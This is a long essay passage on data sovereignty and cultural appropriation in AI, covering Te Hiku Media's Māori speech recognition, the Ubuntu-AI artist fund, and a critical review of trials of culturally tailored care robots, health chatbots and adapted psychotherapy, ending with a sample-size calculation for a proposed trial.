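Protocol can shape software too. In the same volume, Michelle Lee Brown describes a virtual-reality game in which an AI in the form of an eel teaches traditional Basque sayings. The eel won't teach if the player arrives at the wrong phase of the moon, and it may not appear next time if the player quits without ending the session properly. Players would have to learn how to behave towards an elder, whereas most commercial games try to give players what they want.

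### Te Hiku Media's speech recognition

While Brown's game is still only a design, Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, has built working tools. Its work is the best-known example of Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should govern data from and about themselves according to their own customs. Supporters of the principle cite the Treaty of Waitangi and Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which gives Indigenous peoples the right to control their cultural heritage, including oral traditions.

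*He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) describes how the station gathered its recordings. The station belongs to five tribes and has broadcast in Māori since 1990. One presenter, Cissy Midtgard, interviewed elders who had grown up speaking the language, and staff recorded community meetings and the openings of ancestral houses. In 2013, elders and other native speakers met and passed two resolutions that set the station's digital direction. Staff later digitised thousands of hours of tape, but transcribing it by hand was slow, so in 2018 they obtained public funding to teach computers Māori. They also collected recordings through a purpose-built app.

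Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, describe the resulting speech recogniser. Its word error rate fell from 27% to 10% as the team increased the training audio from about 400 hours to 5,000 and changed the model's design. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the speaker said, so 10% means 20 such errors in a 200-word interview.

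The team then trained a version that made fewer errors overall but decided not to release it. Many native speakers in the Far North pronounce "wh" as "h", so they say *hakarongo* for *whakarongo*, "to listen". Earlier models had transcribed their speech in the standard spelling, but the new one sometimes turned *whakamua*, "forward", into *haka mua*, which the team called gibberish. The team's language specialists accepted a different mistake, a confusion between two small words that left the sentences grammatical, but insisted on fixing this one because the model was failing the people it was for. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had led the model to write every "h" sound as "h". It solved the problem by adding about 90 hours of regional Māori speech and more than 500 hours of artificial audio that switched between languages.

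Larger companies had meanwhile tried to buy the rights to the technology. Gazibara, in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*, reports that Te Hiku refused. Peter-Lucas Jones, who now runs the station, said that colonisers had beaten the language out of his grandparents' generation and "now they want to sell our language back to us as a service". The station's case for keeping control can be set out as an argument:

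1. The speakers entrusted their voices to the station, which exists to keep their language alive.
2. The station is therefore the recordings' guardian, and must use them in ways that respect the speakers and return any benefit to their communities.
3. If it sold or freely published the recordings, the companies with the most money and computers would gain the most from them.
4. So it should keep control of them.

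The second premise is the basis of the station's *kaitiakitanga* licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Under the licence, Te Hiku does not claim to own the data, and it decides requests for access according to Māori custom. People who use its transcription tool remain the guardians of whatever they submit, and choose whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service. The station also bought its own computer for training models, at half price, according to 1619 Education's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022).

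Critics are most likely to attack the third premise, because open data can help small groups as well as large companies. Te Hiku replies that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open-source technology. That is probably true for training large models, but less so for a teacher who wants 20 recordings for a lesson. The station also recognises that communities which lock knowledge away to protect it may end up keeping it from their own people. This matters because 84% of the five tribes' members live outside the Far North. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022, updated 2023) says the small team can't answer every request about the licence and puts Indigenous communities first.

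Something for the People's *Peter-Lucas Jones* (2025) put the speech recogniser's accuracy at over 90%. Te Hiku's current programme, Papa Reo, is meant to let smaller Indigenous communities build their own speech tools, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*. The state agreed to fund Papa Reo for seven years from 2020, so Te Hiku will soon need a new grant or another source of income.

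Google has continued to work on the Māori language with the Māori Language Commission, a public body. In 2017 it helped the Commission collect more than 67,000 place names for a pronunciation app. Waatea News (2022) recounts that Google then found its voice platform could not recognise Māori and did not deliver the app. In July 2026, *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (Tukaki, 2026) reported that the two had worked together again and that Google Maps would soon pronounce Māori place names better. In late June, Māori experts had warned in *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (Husband, 2026) that AI could become a new form of colonisation without stronger protections. In August, *Māori-Led AI* (Tukaki, 2026) reported on a new Māori-led partnership that aims to put Māori custom at the centre of AI.

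Te Hiku's refusal protected one archive but could not keep large companies away from the language. The commission's choice is also defensible, because place names appear on road signs, whereas an elder's interview may contain family history that she told to a presenter she knew.

### Paying African artists for training images

Te Hiku keeps its data from most companies, but the Ubuntu-AI platform invites companies to pay for data. *Interim Report for Ubuntu-AI* (Nayebare, Eglash and colleagues, 2023) starts from a dilemma: if African artists let AI companies take their images, they lose control of them, but if they refuse, AI systems will have little information about African art. When the researchers asked an AI-driven website for sample questions about African art, most of the questions it suggested were about Europe, such as when African art first influenced Picasso.

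On the platform, artists upload an image, describe how and why they made the work, and write questions to which it would be a good answer. Any AI company that wants the whole collection must pay into a fund for the artists. Visitors can also follow a link to buy a work, or write to the artist to license an image. For example, an architect who wanted an AI to design a building in the style of a certain basket could pay the weaver.

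The fund pays out by lottery. Nayebare and colleagues set aside $40,000 from an OpenAI research grant, enough to give one artist $1,000 in each of 40 weeks. They reason that if 40,000 artists split the money equally, each would get a dollar, which would not cover the cost of sending it. A lottery makes each payment worth having, but it doesn't make the fund any larger. With 4,000 artists, at most 1% would win, and the average share would be $10.

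They connect the lottery with the African practice of pooling resources, though they acknowledge that the lottery sounds individualistic and plan to let groups combine their tickets. The comparison is loose because every member of a rotating savings club, a common way of pooling money, gets the pot in turn, while most people who enter a lottery get nothing.

By September 2023 the team had put the platform online, made its code open source and set up the prize fund. The report gives no figures for artists, images or winners, and names no outside company that had paid for the data. Artists could comment on one another's work, but the team had not yet carried out its plan to transfer ownership and governance to them. The project shows that researchers can design a system that asks artists first and offers them money, but not that AI companies will pay for such a collection when they can copy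 other images from the web for free.

*An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape* (Nigatu, 2026) summarises a workshop at Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning conference, where participants wanted AI to bring communities direct economic benefits. Nigatu calls it "borderline theatrical" to treat adding African languages to a large dataset as meaningful inclusion.

### Three separate wrongs

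People who complain of cultural appropriation may mean that someone took something without permission, misrepresented it, or kept the benefit. Each can happen without the others. A games company could get a storyteller's consent and pay her well, then misrepresent her story. Another could tell it faithfully with her consent but pay her nothing. The remedies differ too, since the first company would need to correct the story and the second would need to pay her.

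Ubuntu is also the name of a free computer operating system, launched in 2004 by the South African entrepreneur Mark Shuttleworth, whose company Canonical develops it. Abeba Birhane, who studied the values in machine-learning papers, criticises this use of the name. It is hard to show that Shuttleworth needed permission, because ubuntu is an everyday word in several languages, it is neither secret nor reserved for ceremonies, and no council exists that could have given permission.

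The complaint about misrepresentation is stronger. Canonical translates the word as "humanity to others", which is fair but leaves out most of what philosophers argue about, including what people owe their communities. Many programmers now know Ubuntu only as software. This simplifies the idea more than it falsifies it, and the name has probably led some users to look up the ethic.

Anyone in Soweto can benefit by installing the system for free, and giving software away is at least in the spirit of sharing. But Canonical sells support for it and holds the name as a trademark. A developer who modifies the software generally needs Canonical's approval to call the result Ubuntu, though Shuttleworth didn't need anyone's approval when he chose the word. The trademark doesn't stop anyone from using the word in ethics or daily life, so southern Africans have lost little. A company that built its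 brand on their word could still reasonably give something back, such as by paying for versions in southern African languages.

A harder case is a company that cites a tradition without involving any of its members. Suppose a firm in San Francisco sells an assistant to care homes and advertises it as "guided by Lakota kinship". Its staff have read Kite's work but have never worked with a Lakota person. They have permission in one sense, because the licence for *Making Kin with the Machines* lets anyone copy and adapt the text with credit. But the position paper says that reading it is no substitute for a relationship with a particular community.

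The firm's worst fault is misrepresentation. "Guided" implies that somebody guided it, and if a care home chooses the product for that reason, as it might, the firm also profits from trust in people who get nothing from the sale. It could avoid both wrongs by dropping the slogan and saying that Kite's essay had persuaded it to repair its devices for ten years. If it wants to keep the Lakota name, it needs Lakota partners whom it pays and who can withdraw the name. Hiring one adviser who can't refuse anything would make the advertisement look better, but it would still be false.

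### Do ideas belong to anyone?

One objection is that nobody can own an idea. Taking a family's land deprives them of it, but Kite's family still has its protocol after a stranger reads about it. People have always borrowed from other traditions, and if moral insights had owners, nobody could learn from Ubuntu without asking permission.

This is a good defence of using *arguments*. An engineer in Oslo who reads about the sweat lodge and then asks who needs a new server has wronged nobody. The defence doesn't cover a false claim of Lakota guidance, which misleads customers no matter who owns the idea. It also doesn't cover the use of Te Hiku's archive, which holds the voices of particular people who spoke for a particular purpose. Te Hiku Media calls OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper a case study in colonisation because of its use of data, which a company can use without learning any ideas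 from the speakers.

Te Hiku also agrees that it doesn't own the data, and the position paper notes that "ownership" and "property" come from non-Indigenous law. Their claim is closer to a doctor's duty not to sell a patient's medical records, which doesn't depend on owning them. But guardianship doesn't extend to everything a community knows. If Te Hiku claimed control over every sentence in Māori, it would restrict other speakers of the language.

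### Who can give permission?

Another objection is that permission rules give power to self-appointed spokespeople. A company that has to ask "the community" will ask whoever is easiest to reach, and if that person refuses, it can keep asking others until someone agrees. The same difficulty arises when a hospital seeks communal consent for health data. *Making Kin with the Machines* and the position paper both state that none of their contributors speaks for their own community or for Indigenous peoples in general. If one of Pechawis's dinner guests had been the official contact for AI companies, the answer would have depended on which guest it was.

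Gatekeepers may also decide who counts as a member. Ubuntu-AI relies on local organisations to keep lists of "authentic" participants, because the researchers could not check every artist themselves. This is practical, but a weaver who has quarrelled with her guild might never be invited.

Indigenous control can also be harsh. In a short story in the position paper, Michael Running Wolf imagines a Hawaiʻi that has regained its sovereignty and requires every visitor to use an AI guide. The system penalises people for speaking other languages in most public places and uses social credit scores to encourage respectful behaviour. Visitors would have good reason to object to such a system even if most Hawaiians had voted for it.

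These dangers don't justify skipping permission, since the company would then make the decision, and it has even less claim to speak for the community. A company can more easily respect communities' right to decide if it chooses whom to ask based on what it wants to use. A speaker can decide about her own voice and an artist about her own picture. Kite's relatives can decide which of their family's teachings to publish, and a tribal archive needs a body that the tribe's members can question and replace. Te Hiku comes close to this, because five tribes own it through trustees, and elders agreed to its change of direction. But its authority covers only its own recordings, so it can't give a company permission on behalf of all Māori. A company that wants to use another tribe's recordings has to ask that tribe.

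## Whether culturally grounded systems help their users

Te Hiku's elders can decide who uses recordings of their voices without showing that anyone is healthier as a result. But a company that tells a care home its assistant works better because it draws on a tradition is making a causal claim, which must be supported by measurements of how the system helps or harms its users. Researchers have run only a few trials that could provide this evidence, and most were too small to be conclusive.

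### From a familiar greeting to better health

A cultural reference usually has to work in several steps: the user recognises it, accepts the system partly because of it, keeps using the system, and is better off for doing so. For example, a clinic's assistant might open each conversation with a local proverb about sharing burdens, in the hope that patients with high blood pressure will take their tablets. A patient may know the proverb but find it silly coming from a phone. She may enjoy it but stop opening the app after a week. Or she may chat to the assistant every evening and still skip the tablets because they make her dizzy. In that last case, a developer who measured only recognition, approval and use would report success even though she was not taking her tablets.

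*Systematic Review*, a survey of digital programmes to prevent substance use among Black adolescents, describes a study of a programme tailored to African American culture. Black adolescents were more likely than others to call the programme helpful and to say that it reflected African American culture. But it was no better than an untailored programme at changing adolescents' intentions to use tobacco.

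It matters whether users like a system, since people rarely keep using something they dislike, and in a care home an enjoyable afternoon is a benefit in itself. But users also praise a system because it is new or because the person asking their opinion is friendly. A system can help people even if they never think of it as cultural, as a speech recogniser does when it understands an old woman's accent.

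### The CARESSES trial

CARESSES, a European and Japanese project on robots for older people, tried to complete all these steps. In *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*, Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2021) tested Pepper, a talking humanoid robot about four feet tall, in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. They randomly assigned residents to a "culturally competent" Pepper, a control Pepper or usual care with no robot. Twelve residents completed the trial with the culturally competent Pepper, eleven with the control Pepper and ten with usual care.

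The culturally competent robot drew greetings and topics from a database for English, Indian or Japanese culture, depending on how the resident identified. It might wave to an English resident and bring up football or the Second World War. If a resident liked one topic, it inferred that they would probably like related ones. The control robot had a smaller, general database and made no such inferences, so it might bow to an English resident and ask about sumo wrestling. Both versions stored residents' answers and became more personal in the second week.

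Residents had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks. They could talk to the robot, play games, listen to music, watch videos or call relatives, while researchers monitored them from nearby. Before and after the two weeks, the researchers measured loneliness and gave residents the SF-36, a standard questionnaire that scores aspects of physical and mental health from 0 to 100. Residents with a robot also rated its cultural competence after each week.

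| Average score, before → after | Culturally competent robot | Control robot | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing (0–100, higher is better) | 83.0 → 89.3 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 82.8 → 67.6 |
| Freedom from emotional limits on daily activities (0–100, higher is better) | 86.1 → 90.3 | 87.9 → 60.6 | 73.3 → 53.3 |
| Physical health (0–100, higher is better) | 57.2 → 53.9 | 59.1 → 55.1 | 61.7 → 62.6 |
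| Loneliness (8–32, lower is better) | 14.9 → 14.3 | 18.8 → 17.2 | 15.7 → 16.5 |
| Robot's cultural competence (0–28), week one → week two | 20.8 → 22.4 | 19.5 → 21.3 | – |

Emotional wellbeing improved significantly in the group with the culturally competent robot compared with usual care (*p* = 0.019). The improvement was also significant when the researchers combined the two robot groups (*p* = 0.031). They found no significant effect on physical health or loneliness.

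About 70% of the gap in emotional wellbeing came from a fall in the usual-care group, not from a rise among residents with the robot. Scores in the usual-care group also became much more spread out, so the fall may reflect a very bad fortnight for a few residents. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some residents in this group may have been disappointed to see their neighbours get a robot. The researchers compared the two groups on twelve scores. If those scores were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one "significant" result by luck. The scores overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

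Only the comparison between the two robots can show whether cultural competence helped, and the researchers report no significant difference in health or loneliness between those groups. The results closest to significance were the overall mental health score and one of its four parts, emotional limits on daily activities (*p* = 0.066), where the control group got much worse. That part has only three yes-or-no questions, and the control group's decline reflects nine changed answers among eleven people. Residents also barely noticed the difference between the robots, rating the competent one only about one point higher out of 28. The difference may therefore have been too small to affect health or loneliness.

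Even if the culturally competent robot had clearly outperformed the control, the result would have been hard to interpret, because that robot also had more knowledge and a better way of learning. The control's setup led it to ask English pensioners about sumo. A fairer control would have had an equally rich database and no cultural profile.

The trial was also very small. *The CARESSES study protocol* (Papadopoulos, Hill and colleagues, 2020) planned for 45 residents, 15 from each culture, but only three Japanese residents completed the trial. Of the 99 people eligible, 45 agreed to take part and ten dropped out before the tests began. The most common reason for refusing was tiredness. With eleven or twelve people in each robot group, the trial had only about a one in five chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation between the robots' effects. The result gives some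 support to more research on robots in care homes. It gives almost no support to the claim that a robot's cultural knowledge makes people happier, but it doesn't rule the claim out.

### Chatbots for patients, mothers and students

Recognition can itself go wrong. Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues worked with Cierra Sisters, a support organisation for breast cancer survivors, on a chatbot to encourage Black women to book mammograms (*A randomized factorial experiment*, 2026). They showed each of 494 Black women in the United States an animated clip of one of five versions. Four featured a Black woman called Ebony, who was either a doctor or a cancer survivor and spoke either politely or directly. The fifth gave the same information with no name or face.

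Neither trust nor intention to use the chatbot differed significantly across the five versions. The polite doctor scored highest on both, and its lead of 0.34 points out of five over the plain version on intention to use is promising but weak evidence, given the overall results. Many women liked seeing someone who looked like them, but others found the name and the hooped earrings stereotypical, and one said that "Dr. Melissa" would have been just as effective. Several disliked a chatbot claiming that a mammogram had saved its life. The women only watched a clip, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone went for screening.

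*Rosie en Español* (Norell, Marin Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Rosie, a Spanish-language chatbot that Latina mothers helped design for pregnant women and new mothers in the United States. The researchers gave Rosie to 15 women for three months and sent another 15 a children's book each month. The women with Rosie rated their satisfaction at 4.5 out of 5 and asked it an average of 41 questions. But the researchers paid them 50 cents per health question, up to $50, so the number of questions is a poor guide to how much they would have used it without payment.

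Anxiety and stress fell significantly among the women with Rosie, but they also fell among the women who got books, so the improvement isn't proof that Rosie helped. No outcome differed significantly between the groups. The typical woman with Rosie took her baby to 52% of recommended check-ups, compared with 94% in the book group. This difference could be due to chance, or to more of the Rosie group still being pregnant at the start. But it is a reason for developers not to assume that a well-liked health chatbot improves every kind of care.

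The trial was too small to rule out a benefit from Rosie. It also couldn't have shown that cultural tailoring helps, because it compared Rosie with picture books. If the mothers with Rosie had done much better, the reason might have been its use of Spanish, the quick answers in the middle of the night or the payments.

Participants were also paid in *Effect of a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based AI Chatbot on Depression and Loneliness*, a trial of a culturally adapted chatbot for Chinese university students. Of the 50 students given the chatbot, 47 (94%) kept to the programme, compared with the 40–60% typical of digital programmes. The researchers acknowledge that the payment may have helped students keep to it, especially those short of money, and that their adaptation may have missed deeper cultural nuances.

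Work on Ubuntu is at an earlier stage. Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues (2026), in *An Ubuntu-guided large language model framework*, trained a chatbot to help people change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour, using a form of cognitive behavioural therapy based on communal wellbeing. The chatbot is designed to greet people with "Sawubona", use titles such as "Mama" and "Tata", and refer to the Bible or the ancestors where appropriate. Clinical psychologists reviewed it, but the researchers had not yet tested it with users. The Ubuntu scorecard for buying AI is also a proposal without results.

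### How often researchers measure benefit

Evidence that robots help their users is thin, even leaving culture aside. Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues (2026), in *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare*, found 39 studies in which people used a healthcare robot in a real home. Only a handful were randomised trials, and nearly all of those left it unclear whether the people assessing the results knew who had received the robot. Developers had rarely involved users in designing the robots. Apart from two studies in China, all the research took place in high-income countries, so it provides little evidence about most of the places where people complain that foreign technology doesn't suit them.

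Studies of culture and trust are even further removed from daily life. In *Mapping trust and cultural dimensions in Human-Robot Interaction*, Cirasa and Conti found seven suitable studies from the past decade. None put participants in a room with a physical robot, and all treated culture as nationality. Like the attitude surveys and economic games described earlier, such studies can show how people respond to a machine, but not how a year with it affects them.

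Programmes without robots have similar gaps. According to *Cultural tailoring of pain management approaches*, researchers had run pilot or feasibility studies of 17 of 27 culturally tailored pain programmes and had evaluated outcomes more fully for only 11. Just two studies followed patients for more than six months.

### Psychotherapy and the choice of comparison

There is much more evidence on culturally adapted psychotherapy. Therapists have translated treatments, matched patients with therapists of the same background, and rebuilt exercises around local ideas of illness. *A Meta-Analysis of Cultural Adaptations of Psychological Interventions* (Hall, Ibaraki and colleagues, 2016) combined 78 studies with 13,998 participants, 95% of whom were not European American. It measured effects with Hedges' *g*, which, like *d*, expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

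Across all comparisons, adapted treatments outperformed the alternatives by *g* = 0.67, a fairly large effect. But some people in the comparison groups were on a waiting list and received no treatment, so this figure partly reflects the benefit of therapy itself. In studies that compared an adapted treatment with the ordinary version of the same treatment, Hall and colleagues found an effect of 0.52.

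The choice of comparison had an even bigger effect on the results for recovery. The odds that a patient no longer had the disorder were 9.8 times higher with adapted treatment than with no treatment, but about 3.4 times higher than with another active treatment. Developers can likewise expect a chatbot to look more effective when they compare it with no treatment than when they compare it with another active treatment.

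The 0.52 is the best single piece of evidence that adaptation helps, but it rests on relatively few studies, and earlier reviews found anything from almost no benefit to a large one. *Systemic Intervention Through Relational Savoring*, a paper on therapy for Asian American families, notes that only a handful of studies have found adapted CBT more effective than standard CBT. It also warns that adaptation can weaken a treatment by replacing the parts that worked.

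More recent results are less consistent. *The Effectiveness and Outcomes of Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Wakif, Ip and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 trials with 4,787 participants. Adapted CBT reduced anxiety by 0.86 standard deviations, but the plausible range was 0.07 to 1.66, and the effect on depression was not statistically significant. Twelve of the 16 trials compared adapted CBT with usual care or a waiting list. The review excluded apps and other digital formats, so its results apply to chatbots only by analogy.

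Physical measurements avoid the risk that patients give kinder answers out of gratitude. *Effectiveness of Interventions to Improve Glycemic Control* reviews nine trials among Asian and Pacific Islander people with type 2 diabetes in the United States, nearly all of which tested culturally modified programmes. On average, the programmes lowered HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over two or three months, by 0.39 percentage points. This is good evidence that such programmes improve health. But six of the nine trials compared the programme with a waiting list, so the benefit may have come from learning about diabetes rather than from the cultural modifications.

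A few reviews have tried to find out how much of the benefit comes from language alone. *Promising Directions* compared separate trials for people with advanced cancer and found that programmes with fuller cultural adaptation did significantly better than merely translated ones only on quality of life. The trials also differed in their patients and treatments, so researchers have to vary a tradition within one trial to find out what it adds.

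### Separating the tradition from the translation

Heim, a psychologist in Lausanne, came closest to doing this with Burchert and other colleagues in *Effect of Cultural Adaptation of a Smartphone-Based Self-Help Programme* (2024). They compared surface adaptation, such as translated text and familiar pictures, with deep adaptation, which builds on a group's own understanding of illness. All participants were Albanian-speaking immigrants in Switzerland and Germany, and they received a five-session Albanian-language programme for psychological distress. One group's version also used Albanian ways of describing distress, explained the treatment in terms of the participants' own beliefs about suffering, and asked them how getting better might help their family or community.

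The trial enrolled 222 people, but only 18, or 8%, completed the final questionnaires. Five people in one group and six in the other finished the third session. The deeper version therefore didn't keep people in the programme, and it is unknown whether it would have helped them if they had stayed. Earlier trials of the same programme in Lebanon found that it reduced depression. In those trials, a trained helper contacted each participant every week, while in Heim's trial helpers waited for participants to contact them. Weekly contact may do more than cultural content to keep people using an app, though the two populations also differed in other ways.

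A better trial could use the clinic's assistant for patients with high blood pressure, and assign them at random to three versions:

| Version | Local language | Personalisation | Content from the tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Yes | No | No |
| Personal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tradition | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The personal version would ask each patient what she likes to talk about and which relatives, if any, she wants involved. The tradition version would do the same, and add proverbs, stories and explanations of illness that local people had chosen. The personal version would need equally well-written stories of the same length without traditional content, because otherwise the tradition version might do better just by being more entertaining. All three would give the same medical advice and the same number of reminders.

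Researchers could measure the effect of personalisation by comparing the personal version with the language version, and the effect of the tradition by comparing the tradition version with the personal version. CARESSES had no equivalent comparison. Researchers would also have to publish exactly what they counted as the tradition, because there are no agreed guidelines for adapting mental health treatments to different ethnic groups, according to *The cultural adaptation of Western trauma interventions for Indigenous peoples experiencing trauma*.

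The number of patients needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For two groups of equal size, a significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because *d* is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of patients.

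| True effect (*d*) | Patients per version | Total for three versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 192 |
| 0.2 | about 390 | about 1,180 |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 | about 4,700 |

(The formula gives 63 for *d* = 0.5, and a small-sample correction adds one.)

*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* found that chatbots changed young people's health behaviour by only 0.11 standard deviations on average. Adding proverbs to a chatbot will probably have a smaller effect than the chatbot itself, so it would be unwise to plan a trial around an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. Detecting even an effect of 0.11 would take about 1,300 patients per version.

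The average effect shrinks further when people stop using the assistant. Suppose the traditional content helps those who keep using it by 0.5, but only 30% do. The average effect among everyone offered it is then 0.15, and the trial needs about 700 patients per version. Researchers can't just leave out the people who quit, because those who persist may have been healthier or more determined from the start. They also need to follow up the people who quit. Otherwise, at Heim's completion rate, they would have to enrol about 4,900 people per version to end up with 390, and those 390 might be very different from the rest.

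Some choices reduce the number of patients a trial needs. If patients' blood pressure at the start has a correlation of 0.6 with their blood pressure at the end, adjusting for it cuts the 390 patients to about 250. The researchers could also add a fourth version with traditional content but no personalisation. Every patient would then count towards both questions, so about 790 patients in total could be enough instead of 1,180, as long as neither feature changes the effect of the other.

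Some design choices make the trial more expensive. Neighbours may show each other their phones, so the researchers might prefer to give everyone at a clinic the same version. But patients at the same clinic tend to be similar, so each one adds less information. With 20 patients per clinic and a modest intraclass correlation of 0.05, the number needed almost doubles, to about 770 patients in 39 clinics for each version. No small company could afford this alone, but a health ministry about to buy an assistant for the whole country could run the trial as part of the rollout.

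### Who decides what counts as a benefit

Some critics would object that such a trial imposes an outsider's idea of benefit. The researchers judge the community's tradition by a measure that the community didn't choose, such as blood pressure or a depression score. Hall and colleagues give this objection some support, since they found that research had not adequately tested whether treatments, adapted or not, relieve forms of distress specific to a culture. A trial that doesn't measure such distress could therefore miss a real benefit.

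Earlier research had found that Albanian-speaking immigrants in Switzerland understood suffering as a part of life, given by God or fate, that they should bear with *durim*, or endurance. In Heim's trial, the researchers predicted that the deeply adapted version would work partly by weakening these fatalistic beliefs. That may be good for someone with treatable depression, but it uses people's own ideas to talk them out of one of those ideas, and someone who values their endurance might not see that as respect for their culture.

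The best reply is that communities can choose the outcomes. Before the trial begins, patients in the town could decide that they care most about being well enough to attend weddings, fasting safely or having fewer quarrels about medicine, all of which researchers can measure. Heim and colleagues also let participants describe their own problems and rate them over time, so each person's results could be judged by what mattered to her. The community has to choose before the results are known. Otherwise, a developer could search through 30 outcomes and claim that the community valued the two that improved.

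Choosing outcomes locally raises the question of who represents the town. If elders choose family harmony, an assistant could score well by persuading the grandmother to stop objecting to her operation. The researchers should therefore ask her in private whether she felt free to refuse, and report deaths, hospital admissions and pressure on patients even if the committee did not ask for them. The chosen outcomes also limit what a seller can claim. Making people prouder of their language is worthwhile, but it does not justify advertising an assistant as a treatment for high blood pressure.

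A further objection is that nobody can split a culture into parts and test them one at a time. *Cultural and Contextual Adaptation of Digital Health Interventions* questions the usual practice of isolating the "cultural" components of a programme, because context affects whether the programme works. A proverb may comfort a patient when her aunt says it at the bedside and mean nothing on a screen. If the town's elders share this objection, researchers can compare the community's whole system with the ordinary one. The clinic could then decide which system to keep, but it would not know whether the tradition, the design meetings or the aunt's recordings of the proverbs had made the difference.
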